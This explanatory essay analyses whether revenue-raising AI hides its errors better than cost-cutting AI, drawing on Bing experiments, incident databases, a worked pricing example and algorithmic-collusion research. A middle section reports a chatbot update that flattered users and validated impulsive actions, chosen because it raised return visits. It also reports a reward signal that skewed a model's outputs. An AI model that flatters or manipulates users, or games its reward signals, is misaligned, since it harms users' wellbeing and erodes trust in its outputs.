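# Whether AI used to raise revenue hides its failures better than AI used to cut costs

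## The claim and the distinctions needed to test it

Growth uses of AI are meant mainly to raise revenue, for example by setting prices, choosing which advertisement a person sees, trying to close a sale, or ranking sales leads (possible buyers) by how likely they are to buy. Cost-cutting uses are meant mainly to lower spending, for example by reviewing insurance claims or answering questions that would otherwise take up an employee's time. The line is rough because one system can do both. A chatbot that handles complaints may also sell upgrades, in which case its main purpose determines its category.

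One claim is that errors are better hidden when AI is used to raise revenue than when it is used to cut costs, because customers, rather than the firm, bear the resulting losses. "Hidden" here means that the people who could correct an error either don't notice it or have no pressing reason to mention it, not that the software conceals it.

### The claim at its strongest

Suppose a customer-service chatbot at one company pays out $50,000 in refunds that the firm did not owe. The refund budget runs over, and a manager asks why. At another company, a pricing system overcharges customers by $50,000. Revenue rises, and the manager who would have investigated a shortfall instead credits the new system and perhaps extends it to more products. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, and the argument requires only that people look harder for the cause of a bad result than a good one.

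Something close to this happened at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave users very poor search results during an experiment. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. The paper compares this to a shop that raises its prices, which increases takings at once but drives customers away later. So a failure can look like success on the figures executives use to judge a product. The case doesn't show that such failures stay hidden, since Bing's staff found the bug, but errors that nobody found could not have been reported in a paper.

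### Who pays, and who can see it

The claim links a system's purpose, who bears the loss from its errors, and whether that party can see the loss, but these don't always go together. An error's inside loss is the part that the deploying firm bears, and its outside loss is the part that falls on customers or other people outside the firm. Many errors cause both, often at different times. For example, an overcharge costs customers money today and may cost the firm refunds, fines or lost business next year. The examples below are classified by who bears most of the loss.

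| | Mostly inside loss | Mostly outside loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Growth use** | A lead-scoring model ranks good prospects last, and the firm never calls them. | A pricing system charges customers more than the firm intended. |
| **Cost-cutting use** | A customer-service chatbot grants refunds that the firm does not owe. | A claims-review system refuses valid insurance claims. |

Neither the row nor the column determines how visible a failure is. The mistaken refunds appear in the firm's accounts, but the lost sales don't, because accounts don't record forgone revenue, the money the firm would have earned without the error. Among outsiders, a policyholder whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim knows about the refusal, though not always that it was wrong. A shopper who pays 4% too much may not know what the right price was.

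This already gives some reason to doubt the claim. An error that costs the firm money prompts an investigation only if the firm notices the cost. A wrongly refused insurance claim lowers the insurer's spending, which is what the insurer wanted from the system, so an error in a cost-cutting use can also look like good performance.

### Detection, repair and reporting

Detection is the moment when someone inside the firm knows that the system has failed. The discovery lag is the time from the start of the error to its detection. Repair is whatever stops the error, and may include paying people back. Reporting means telling customers, a regulator, investors or the public. A firm can detect and repair an error without reporting it. For example, an engineer might notice wrong prices and correct them the next day without anyone outside the firm being told. Outsiders can also discover an error before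 the firm does, as when a customer complains to a newspaper about a problem that nobody at the firm has noticed.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that companies that develop and deploy AI can collect comprehensive data on their own systems' failures but have poor incentives to share some of what they learn. Outside researchers therefore work mostly from incident databases, public catalogues of cases in which AI caused harm, compiled mainly from news reports.

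The best-known catalogue of AI incidents is probably the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a media report, and editors review the submissions. The database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports when Richards, Benn and Zilka analysed it in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Its definition of an incident covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated catalogue. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its software retrieves news events that carry AI-related tags, and language models then sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated events.

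*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies how organisations respond to AI incidents, based on 9,705 news articles in three databases. It covers only the responses that the media reported, so it leaves out failures that organisations fixed quietly.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw incident count mixes how readily people observe and report harm, how widely firms have deployed the systems, and how often each use does harm. To compare growth and cost-cutting uses, we also need to separate observing harm from reporting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pricing systems and claims systems each make 1,000 errors. Firms detect 300 of the pricing errors and 600 of the claims errors. One in five detected pricing errors becomes public, compared with one in ten detected claims errors. A database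 would then list 60 of each. A reader would conclude that the two uses hide errors equally well, although firms had missed 700 pricing errors and only 400 claims errors.

### What counts as a failure

A failure, or error, is an output that departs from what the firm intended, what it promised its customers or what the law required. The meaning of the claim depends on which standard applies, and prices are the clearest example.

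A hotel room might be priced at $180 because a software fault added $30 to the $150 the firm meant to charge, without anyone at the firm knowing. The claim is about detection, meaning whether anyone will notice the fault.

The firm may have intended to charge $180, but its website promises to match any lower price and a rival site offers the same room for $150. Staff know the price but may not know that it breaks the promise, and the revenue figures won't show the problem because revenue is on plan. If someone does notice, the question becomes whether the firm reports it. The same applies to a price that breaks a law.

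It may also be that the price involves no fault and breaks no promise or law. The guest pays $180 because the system correctly estimated that this guest would. By the definition above, nothing has failed, even if the guest resents the price. The legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill argues that sellers maximise profit by charging as close as possible to what each consumer is willing to pay, and that willingness to pay reflects people's mistaken beliefs as well as their preferences. When a system sets prices by targeting mistaken beliefs that inflate demand, its correct operation hurts consumers more than pricing that targets preferences would, and may also make the market less efficient.

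Counting such prices as failures more or less settles the question in advance, because nobody inside a firm will "detect" an outcome that the firm ordered. Excluding them makes the claim narrower and possible to disprove.

Incident databases can include harm that involves no malfunction. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) restates the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system. The AI Incident Database classes 560 incidents as unintentional and 416 as intentional, with 12 in neither group. An intentional incident is not necessarily one in which a firm intended the harm. MIT's *incident overview* also classes about half of incidents as intentionally caused, but the most common purpose of the AI systems it covers is generating deepfake video, a very different use from a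 hotel's pricing software. Counts from these sources measure harm, only some of which comes from error in the sense relevant to the claim.

### Two rival views

A rival view is that growth uses hide their failures less well, because firms measure revenue constantly and so may watch these uses most closely. Kohavi and colleagues report that experiments at Bing commonly moved annual revenue by millions of dollars, and that reversing one wrong decision could pay for a team of analysts. Staff therefore spent weeks or months on a single strange result. They also checked whether revenue gains came from making the product worse for users. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, Bing's own account, describes a test of extra links in advertisements that had to raise revenue per user without worsening measures of user engagement. The links raised revenue but worsened engagement, so the team showed fewer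 advertisements per query. The combined changes brought in tens of millions of dollars a year in extra revenue, with a neutral effect on users. If claims departments rarely run tests of this kind, errors in claims review could easily last longer than errors in pricing.

However, an error at customers' expense can push up the very figure that firms watch so closely. Linden (2012), a former Amazon engineer, recalled pop-up advertisements that won their tests at Amazon and then stayed up for months, until staff could show that they were hurting customers' long-term happiness and the company's revenue. The pop-ups were a deliberate feature and did not involve AI, but Amazon was measuring the whole time and the short-run figure was still misleading. Close monitoring helps if the firm also tracks a measure that worsens when customers are harmed.

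The other rival explanation is that an AI system's purpose matters little once we know who bears the loss from its errors. An overcharge raises a shop's revenue, and a wrongly refused claim lowers an insurer's costs. Both errors increase profit and improve the standing of whoever runs the system. On this view, AI used to raise revenue hides more errors only to the extent that its errors fall on customers more often. They may well do so on average, but purpose is then only a rough proxy for who bears the loss, and a regulator or auditor would do better to ask about the loss directly.

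The three positions make different predictions about errors when the same party bears the loss. For example, outsiders pay for both overcharges and wrongly refused claims. If growth uses hide errors better, overcharges should go undetected for longer. If firms watch revenue more closely, they should find overcharges sooner. If only the loss-bearer matters, the two should last about equally long, and both should outlast mistaken refunds, which the firm pays for itself. But policyholders can see a refusal, while shoppers often cannot see an overcharge, so a longer lag for overcharges might be due to visibility rather than purpose. A fair comparison needs pairs of errors that are equally visible to the people who lose money, such as an overcharge buried in a bill and an underpayment buried in a claims settlement.

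### What a direct test would need

A direct test would code a large set of failures for the system's purpose, who bore the loss, who discovered the failure, and how long it went undiscovered. Ideally the set would come from firms' internal records, because a sample of publicised failures omits the ones that stayed hidden. No published study appears to have coded all four variables.

In the nearest study, *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and matched 1,901 of them to companies' filings with the US securities regulator. They coded the kind of harm, who suffered it, which organisation provided or deployed the system, and when the harm began. They did not code the system's commercial purpose, who discovered the harm or how long it lasted. Records gave a start date for only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents, so more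 than half lack even the first of the two dates needed to calculate a discovery lag. The study also observed disclosures, not costs, so it cannot distinguish an incident that cost the firm nothing from one whose cost the firm left out.

Its main result gives some support to the loss-bearer view. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information people rely on. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies include a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. But filings only show what companies tell investors, and companies may know much more.

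The closest work on who discovers failures is *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which coded 202 privacy and ethics incidents by who first revealed them to the public. Victims and members of the public formed the largest group. But the person who reveals a failure may not be the first to know of it. An engineer inside the firm, for example, may have known for a year. The study dates incidents by the year they became public, and its discussion includes the caveat that matters known only inside organisations are missing or under-represented.

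Official reporting could provide better data if the forms had fields for it. Perset and colleagues set out 29 items for a common international incident report. One is the business function involved, which would be a fair proxy for purpose because the options include sales, marketing and customer service. Others cover the affected parties, the size of any economic loss, the date of the first known occurrence and the action taken. All of these are optional. Submitters must state their own relation to the incident, but no item records who discovered the failure or when. A regulator that adopted the list unchanged could count failures in sales and customer service separately, but would not know which kind firms took longer to find.

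## What a firm's own measurements show when an error raises revenue

Managers who watch sales and profit will catch an error only if it moves those figures in a direction that worries them. That depends partly on how large the error is and how close the firm's price already was to the most profitable one.

### A worked pricing example

Suppose a firm is the only seller of a product, and the number of units customers buy is 100 minus the price. They buy 40 units at a price of 60 and 35 at a price of 65. Each unit costs the firm 20, so its profit is (price − 20) × (100 − price). Profit peaks at a price of 60, where the firm earns 40 on each of 40 units, or 1,600 in total. Customers also gain at that price, since the keenest would have paid almost 100. Consumer surplus, the gap between the most buyers would have paid and what they do pay, averages 20 a unit, or 800 in total.

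A software fault then adds 5 to the price. The firm earns an extra 5 on each of the 35 units it still sells, or 175 in total, but loses its margin of 40 on each of the five units it no longer sells, or 200 in total. Profit falls by 25, or 1.6%. Customers pay the extra 175 and lose another 12.5 on the five purchases they no longer make, so they lose 187.5, more than seven times as much as the firm. If the fault had cut the price by 5 instead, the firm would still have lost 25, but customers would have gained 212.5.

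The firm loses so little because 60 is its best price. Near that price, the gain from charging slightly more on each remaining sale almost offsets the loss from the sales that disappear. Raising the price from 60 to 61 costs the firm 1, and the next four increases of 1 cost it 3, 5, 7 and 9, for a total of 25. The firm's total loss is always the square of the error. Customers pay more for each unit they still buy and get no offsetting gain, so their loss grows roughly in proportion to the error. For an upward error of *e*, they lose 40*e* − *e*²/2. The loss is therefore split most unevenly when the error is small. An upward error of 1 costs the firm 1 and its customers 39.5.

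If weekly profit normally varies by 5%, a fall of 1.6% won't stand out. So when the firm starts from the best price, the undercharge is as hard to detect from profit figures as the overcharge.

The direction of a pricing error matters when the firm meant to charge less than the most profitable price, perhaps because it wants to win customers or doesn't know how much they would pay. Suppose it meant to charge 50, which would bring a profit of 1,500. Charging 55 by mistake raises profit to 1,575 and charging 45 cuts it to 1,375, so only the undercharge looks like a fault. If the firm had meant to charge more than the most profitable price, overcharges would lower its profit and undercharges would raise it.

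| Intended price | Price charged | Change in revenue | Change in profit | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 65 | −125 | −25 | −187.5 |
| 60 | 55 | +75 | −25 | +212.5 |
| 50 | 55 | −25 | +75 | −237.5 |
| 50 | 45 | −25 | −125 | +262.5 |

Revenue and profit don't always move together, which complicates the claim. The overcharge from 50 to 55 raises profit but slightly lowers revenue, because the firm serves fewer people. When the intended price is 60, undercharging raises revenue, so a team that looked only at revenue would mistake an error that lowers profit for a success. Revenue and profit nearly match where an extra sale costs the firm almost nothing, as with search advertisements.

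So far the buyers have seen the wrong price and reacted to it. Suppose instead that they see a price of 60, decide to buy 40 units, and are then billed at 65. The firm loses no sales, so its revenue and profit both rise by 200, and customers pay 200 more than they expected. This case supports the claim most strongly, because the firm gains from the error even though it had already found its best price.

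The example assumes one seller, fixed demand and no customers who leave later, and real markets break all three assumptions to some degree. Rivals make sales fall faster when a price is too high. Shifts in demand make it harder to identify why profit changed. Customers who leave later can turn the gain into a loss. If the overcharge from 50 to 55 eventually drives away 10% of customers, profit settles at about 1,418, below the 1,500 that the firm earned before the error. The firm breaks even if it loses just under 5% of customers. Because the extra profit arrives before customers leave, a manager who checks the figures in the first week sees only the gain.

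### Why worse search results earned Bing more

The bug at Bing also raised queries and revenue per user immediately, although the advertisements had not improved. It had made the ordinary search results worse, so the advertisements were more useful by comparison and people clicked on them more.

Kohavi and colleagues list query share (Bing's share of all searches) and revenue per search among the top long-term goals of Bing's executives. They point out that if short-term changes in these figures during experiments were a reliable guide to those goals, Bing would degrade its results on purpose.

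To find a better measure, they split the monthly number of queries into three factors: the number of users, the sessions per user, and the queries per session. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users doesn't help in an experiment, because the experimenters set the size of each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, since it may rise because people are struggling or fall because they have given up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise when people are satisfied, because they come back more often. Bing made it a key part of the overall criterion it uses to judge experiments.

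A bug that drives people away should look bad on this measure, provided the experiment runs long enough for them to leave. Using the measure means assuming that people come back because the product served them well, which is reasonable for a search engine.

### A chatbot that people came back to

That assumption failed at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. This sycophancy was an error by OpenAI's own standard, because the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discourages it.

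OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, scores that make highly rated kinds of response more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, the company ran automated evaluations, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, in which randomly chosen groups use different versions. The automated evaluations generally looked good and the test users seemed to like the model, but some experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy that could have shown whether the experts were right, and it launched the update based on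 the users' response.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI had come to treat the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly as an important measure. Four employees told the reporters that test users were more likely to come back every day to a version known internally as HH. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that HH was too inclined to keep conversations going, but was overruled.

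So the error improved a figure much like the one Bing had adopted as its safeguard. People who return to a search engine have probably found it useful, but they may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. A measure that helps a firm catch one kind of error can improve because of another, so the firm has to know what sort of harm it is looking for before it can choose a measure well.

OpenAI detected the problem quickly once everyone had the update. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and users complained immediately. By Sunday the company had enough evidence to act, and on Monday it began a full rollback. On its own, this timeline favours the view that firms quickly find errors in AI used to raise revenue.

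However, the version that OpenAI went back to, released in late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had had the problem. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people describing extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a less validating model became the default only in August, so a milder form of the error lasted about four months, compared with days for the blatant form. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but we can't tell from this count how many of the crises the sycophancy caused.

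### Bugs that users noticed first

OpenAI's measurements were favourable. Anthropic's barely moved while customers complained about its Claude models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run Claude, which made its answers intermittently worse in August and early September 2025. The first began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. Two more followed on August 25 and 26, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the misrouting much worse. At its peak on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

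Anthropic gives several reasons for its slow diagnosis. Its evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff didn't immediately connect them to that day's traffic change. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

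The misrouting lasted about four weeks before the first fix. It had no obvious commercial benefit for Anthropic, and the company had good reason to fix it. So a long discovery lag alone is not evidence that a firm profits from an error. Sometimes the tests are not sensitive enough. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Better engineering might have caught at least one of the bugs without help from customers.

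Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems. Something similar happened the following spring all the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a new round of complaints to three changes in its tools:

- On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code did before answering, to reduce long waits. It reversed this on April 7, after users said they would rather have the better answers.
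- On March 26 it released a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user resumed an idle session. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16 it told the model to write less, which made its code worse. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

Only the March 26 change was a bug in the usual sense. It passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and went unnoticed when Anthropic's own staff used the product. Two unrelated internal experiments made it difficult to reproduce. Weeks of internal testing of the April 16 instruction showed no decline, and Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it later ran a broader set.

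Each of the three changes was meant to save time, computation or words. The savings were easy to measure, unlike the damage to quality, as one would expect when AI is used to cut costs, although these changes were made to a product that the firm sells. The March 26 bug may also have deprived customers of usage they had paid for. Anthropic believes the bug caused the separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly, because the tool had to reprocess material it would otherwise have stored. A subscriber who runs out early might well buy more, but Anthropic's account contains no figures on that. The company reset the limits for all subscribers on April 23.

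*Where the goblins came from* (2026), which OpenAI published in the same month, describes a lighter case in which its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. No evaluation had flagged the problem. Users complained in November 2025 that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the resulting check. The check showed that once GPT-5.1 was out, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. OpenAI eventually found that a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned such creatures, and that the mentions had spread to answers outside that personality. The harm was trivial, but the error lasted through several model releases because it did not worsen any existing measure.

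These accounts come from companies whose customers complained loudly and publicly. An AI company whose customers never noticed an error would have had much less reason to write about it.

### Alarms, guardrails and holdouts

Growth teams have known for years that an error can raise revenue, and they have built safeguards against such errors. Those safeguards are the best reason to doubt that failures are harder to detect when AI is used to raise revenue than when it is used to cut costs.

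A firm's basic defence is to experiment constantly. If it randomly assigns some users to a new version and keeps the others on the old one, a difference in revenue between the groups is probably due to the new version and not to the season or a rival's mistake. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Introduction and Motivation*, report that Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year.

Bing also has an alarm for revenue that is too high. In 2012 a developer there tested an idea that had waited for more than six months, which was to lengthen the titles of advertisements by adding the first line of text below them. The alarm went off within hours. Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain that such alarms usually indicate a serious bug, such as one that records revenue twice or breaks everything on the page except the advertisements. This time revenue really had risen by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year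 in the United States alone, and the main measures of user experience did not fall significantly. Bing repeated the experiment several times over a long period to confirm the result. In the strongest version of the claim, a manager would have taken credit for the increase without checking it.

Some checks don't depend on revenue. In *A Dirty Dozen*, Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) describe how Microsoft compares the number of users in each group of an experiment with the number the design called for. If the experiment should split users evenly and doesn't, something has gone wrong, whatever happened to sales. The researchers suggest that the most common trap in reading results is mistaking the effect of a bug in a new feature for the effect of the feature itself.

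Guardrail metrics are measures that must not worsen while a team tries to improve its main target. Page load time is a typical one at Microsoft. Teams there accept a small increase, because almost any new feature slows a page a little, but they generally reject a large one. Most teams calculate hundreds of measures for each experiment but use only a handful to decide whether a feature goes ahead.

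Small deteriorations can add up, and a two-week test won't show what people do after six months. To measure these effects, a firm can use a long-run holdout, a randomly chosen group that it leaves out of its changes for a long time. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes one at Facebook, which runs thousands of tests a day and withholds all the changes from some users to measure the combined effect. Collis and colleagues used this holdout to study advertising over nine years, because people can take a while to adjust their behaviour.

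Google's work on advertising offers the best example of a long-run measurement changing a firm's mind. Its researchers wanted to know whether people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them, an effect they call ads blindness. An ordinary test tends to miss this effect. It takes weeks to become observable, according to Google slides released by the US Department of Justice (2023).

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) summarise the method in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. One group of users sees a changed set of advertisements for a long period while another sees the usual ones. Google then shows both groups the same advertisements and compares how often they click. Any difference must come from what people learned earlier. The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, reports that the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked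 on, including the quality of the pages they led to, drove the effect. The researchers also built a model that predicts the long-run effect from short-run measures, so that teams don't have to wait months for every decision.

*Focus on the Long-term* (Linden, 2022) explains that showing fewer advertisements made Google less money at first but more in the end, so Google cut advertising on mobile devices by 50%. This is a strong counterexample to the claim, because a firm that depended on advertising income found that its own success measure was misleading, worked out by how much, and gave up short-run revenue to correct it.

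### Customers who notice and can leave

Google found the harm because its users stopped looking at advertisements, which reduced clicks, and a long enough experiment could detect the lost revenue. If people had kept clicking on poor advertisements, the same method would have favoured showing more of them. Measuring long-run revenue reveals harm to people outside the firm only to the extent that the harm eventually causes the firm a loss too.

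For that to happen, customers have to notice that something is wrong and have an alternative. Claude Code's users met both conditions in 2026, since many were professional programmers who worked closely with the tool and could switch to a rival's. Fortune (2026) reported that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". An error that provokes this reaction will not inflate revenue figures for long.

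Errors in bills are harder to spot. In April 2026 Google overcharged some developers who used its Gemini models. A thread on Google's developer forum, *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage* (2026), includes updates on correcting the bills and on spending caps that had failed to stop the overcharge. One customer in the thread dated the bug to April 7–14. The fault was in the billing rather than the AI, but it is the kind of error that raises a firm's revenue while customers keep buying as before. The thread's title suggests that someone caught it because their costs had risen even though they had used the service less. Developers can check a bill against their own usage records, but most people who buy a hotel room or a train ticket have nothing similar to check the price against.

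A customer who notices an overcharge may not get it corrected without publicity. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports on its blog that a bug led Claude Code to charge a customer extra. Anthropic's support staff at first said they could not compensate the customer for incorrect billing. After a post about this reply drew 1.4 million views, an Anthropic employee apologised and promised affected users a refund and a month's credit. A vendor's blog is not the best source for a story about another company, but if the account is right, the customer knew about the error before the people who could fix it took it seriously.

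Other customers notice the error but have to stay. A policyholder partway through a contract may resent a charge and still pay it, and so may a patient at the only hospital in town. When people buy something only once a decade, the firm has no return visits to count. The people a lead-scoring system wrongly ranks last never hear from the firm, so they can't complain or leave. In all these cases, a guardrail metric based on customers' behaviour could stay level while the error continued.

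The statistical defences also have gaps. An alarm for high revenue has to allow for ordinary increases, or it would go off all the time. In the pricing example, the overcharge from 50 to 55 raises profit by 5%, and an alarm set at 10% would miss it. An experiment compares two groups, so a fault that affects both equally produces no difference. A holdout group that still uses the old version solves that problem only if the old version doesn't have the same fault.

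A firm can find pricing errors, such as a stray digit, before any customer complains by comparing a random sample of bills with the prices it meant to charge. This check requires a separate record of the intended prices. A shop with a price list has one, but a firm that uses a trained model to set a different price for each customer may have no record except the model's own output.

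## Pricing algorithms whose errors customers pay for

A firm with no separate record of its intended prices has to judge its pricing model by sales and profit, the same figures the model learns from. If sales hold up at a high price for a reason the model doesn't account for, the software will keep charging that price, and managers reading the sales report will see nothing wrong.

### How a pricing algorithm learns

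Pricing software generally uses past prices and sales to estimate how many units customers will buy at each price, then charges the price it estimates will be most profitable. It adds the resulting sales to its data and repeats the process. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports that the data may also include costs, market conditions and rivals' prices. It also cites developers' statements that a large majority of users let the software run without human intervention.

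Software can learn about a price only by charging it. A shop that has always sold a kettle for $30 doesn't know how many it would sell at $35, and finding out may cost it some profit. Programmers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to choose among slot machines. One standard solution, the upper confidence bound method, gives each price a score:

score = average profit so far at this price + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

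Here *t* is the current period, and *n* is how many times the software has already charged the price. The second term is a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. Each period, the software charges the price with the highest score. A firm with no rivals will eventually find its most profitable price this way.

### Two sellers that ignore each other

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, asked what happens when two competing firms use this method and each firm's software treats that firm as the only seller. This modelling error is plausible because leaving out rivals makes the problem much simpler. The paper cites an estimate that only 2.4% of sellers of best-selling goods on Amazon used software that took account of rivals' prices.

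In the main simulation, the firms' products cost nothing to make and demand stays the same throughout. The quantities below are 1,000 times those in the paper, to make them easier to read. A firm sells 480 units, minus 9 for every cent it charges, plus 6 for every cent its rival charges. If both firms understood this and competed, each would charge 40 cents. A single owner of both firms would charge 80 cents. A firm's profit at these two prices is:

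| | Rival charges 40 cents | Rival charges 80 cents |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges 40 cents** | $144 | $240 |
| **Firm charges 80 cents** | $0 | $192 |

A firm earns more by charging 40 cents than 80 cents, whatever its rival charges, and it sells nothing if it charges 80 cents while its rival charges 40. But suppose both firms happen to try 40 cents in one period and 80 cents in the next. Each firm's sales fall from 360 units to 240 when its price doubles, so its revenue rises and the higher price looks better.

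Hansen and colleagues prove that the two firms must end up charging the same price if each has only two prices to choose from and demand has no random variation. Each firm tries each price once in the first two periods. After that the two programs have identical records, so they calculate identical scores and choose the same price every period. From then on, neither firm sees what happens when their prices differ. The bonus term makes both return to the low price together now and then, but the share of periods at the low price shrinks towards zero.

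Random variation in sales can break this pattern because it gives the firms different records. The researchers simulated firms with 91 possible prices over 2 million periods. When sales were very noisy, the median price ended up between 45 and 48 cents, which the paper treats as competitive. With the least noise it was 75 cents, close to the monopoly price. (The abstract says that the firms overestimate customers' sensitivity to price. The paper's own demand equation implies the opposite, and it's an underestimate that would lead a firm to charge more.)

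At 80 cents each firm earns a third more than it would under competition, and customers pay double. The price is still a mistake by the firm's own standard. While its rival charges 80 cents, a firm could charge 53 cents and earn $256 instead of $192, so it forgoes $64 in revenue. A firm that found the error and cut its price would gain only until its rival did the same, after which both would earn $144. Hansen and colleagues suggest that firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified". This may be the purest example of an error that makes a firm money, since the firm is better off than if everyone's software had worked properly.

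The effect is fragile, though. When the simulated firms used a different method that picked a price at random 1% of the time, prices settled at about 41 cents. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) finds, for a broader class of programs, that matching firms whose learning methods have no randomness always end up with high prices, while firms that keep enough randomness never do in the long run. So the random experiments that growth teams already run could prevent the problem. But *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that prices can rise above the competitive level even when firms experiment independently, if they use simpler software that fits a demand curve without rivals' prices and then charges the best price according to that curve.

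There is little evidence from real markets. Hansen and colleagues examined 830 products sold on Amazon in 2014 and 2015. For some products the top two sellers' prices moved almost together, and for others almost independently, as in the simulations. The top two also charged more, relative to other sellers, for products whose demand seemed steadiest. But the researchers inferred demand from the flow of customer reviews, and they didn't know what software the sellers used. They do not claim that their mechanism caused the pattern.

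### The same mistake at both shops

A firm that charges too much normally loses customers to a cheaper rival, and the lost sales signal the mistake, unless the rival makes the same mistake about the same customer. Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) model this case in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*. Two firms sell identical goods, and each uses software to decide whether to offer a customer the full price or a discount. The errors of the two programs may be independent, or they may coincide because the firms bought the same data or built on the same model.

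Suppose, with invented numbers, 100 customers arrive. A sale earns $30 at full price and $10 at a discount. Seventy-five would pay full price if they had to, and 25 would buy only at the discount. Each firm's software classifies 80% of each group correctly. If only one firm offers a discount to a customer who would pay full price, that customer takes it nine times out of ten.

Each firm wrongly quotes the full price to five of the 25 poorer customers. If the firms' errors are independent, on average only one poorer customer gets the full price from both firms. If the errors are identical, all five do, and they buy nothing. Better-off customers also lose when the errors are identical, because only 15 of the 75 get a discount offer from at least one firm, compared with 27 when the errors are independent. Each firm's expected profit is nevertheless higher with identical errors, at $1,075 rather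 than $999, even though more customers buy nothing. Neither firm loses sales to the other because of the shared error, so neither has a reason to look for it.

Jo and colleagues prove that consumers do worse as the errors become more alike, provided both firms still find it worthwhile to follow their software. Whether the firms benefit depends on how readily customers switch. Let *R* be the profit from a full-price sale divided by the profit from a discounted one, and θ the share of customers who would pay the full price. Firms prefer matching errors if the chance that a customer buys at full price despite a rival's discount is below

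(*R*θ − 1) / (2θ(*R* − 1))

In the example, the 10% chance is below the threshold of about 42%, so the firms gain. They may even prefer less accurate software. With the same *R*, θ and 10% chance, both firms do better with a shared model that is right 60% of the time than with independent models that are right 72% of the time.

The researchers also trained two kinds of model on Californian census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, as a stand-in for willingness to pay. The simpler kind was less accurate, but two firms that used it made more similar errors, and under some conditions both earned more with it. The results show that the incentive could exist. However, the study models only two firms, assumes they know all the parameters, and does not test whether real firms choose software this way.

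### German petrol stations

The best evidence of what pricing software does to a real market comes from Germany, where it became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to rivals, crude oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test.

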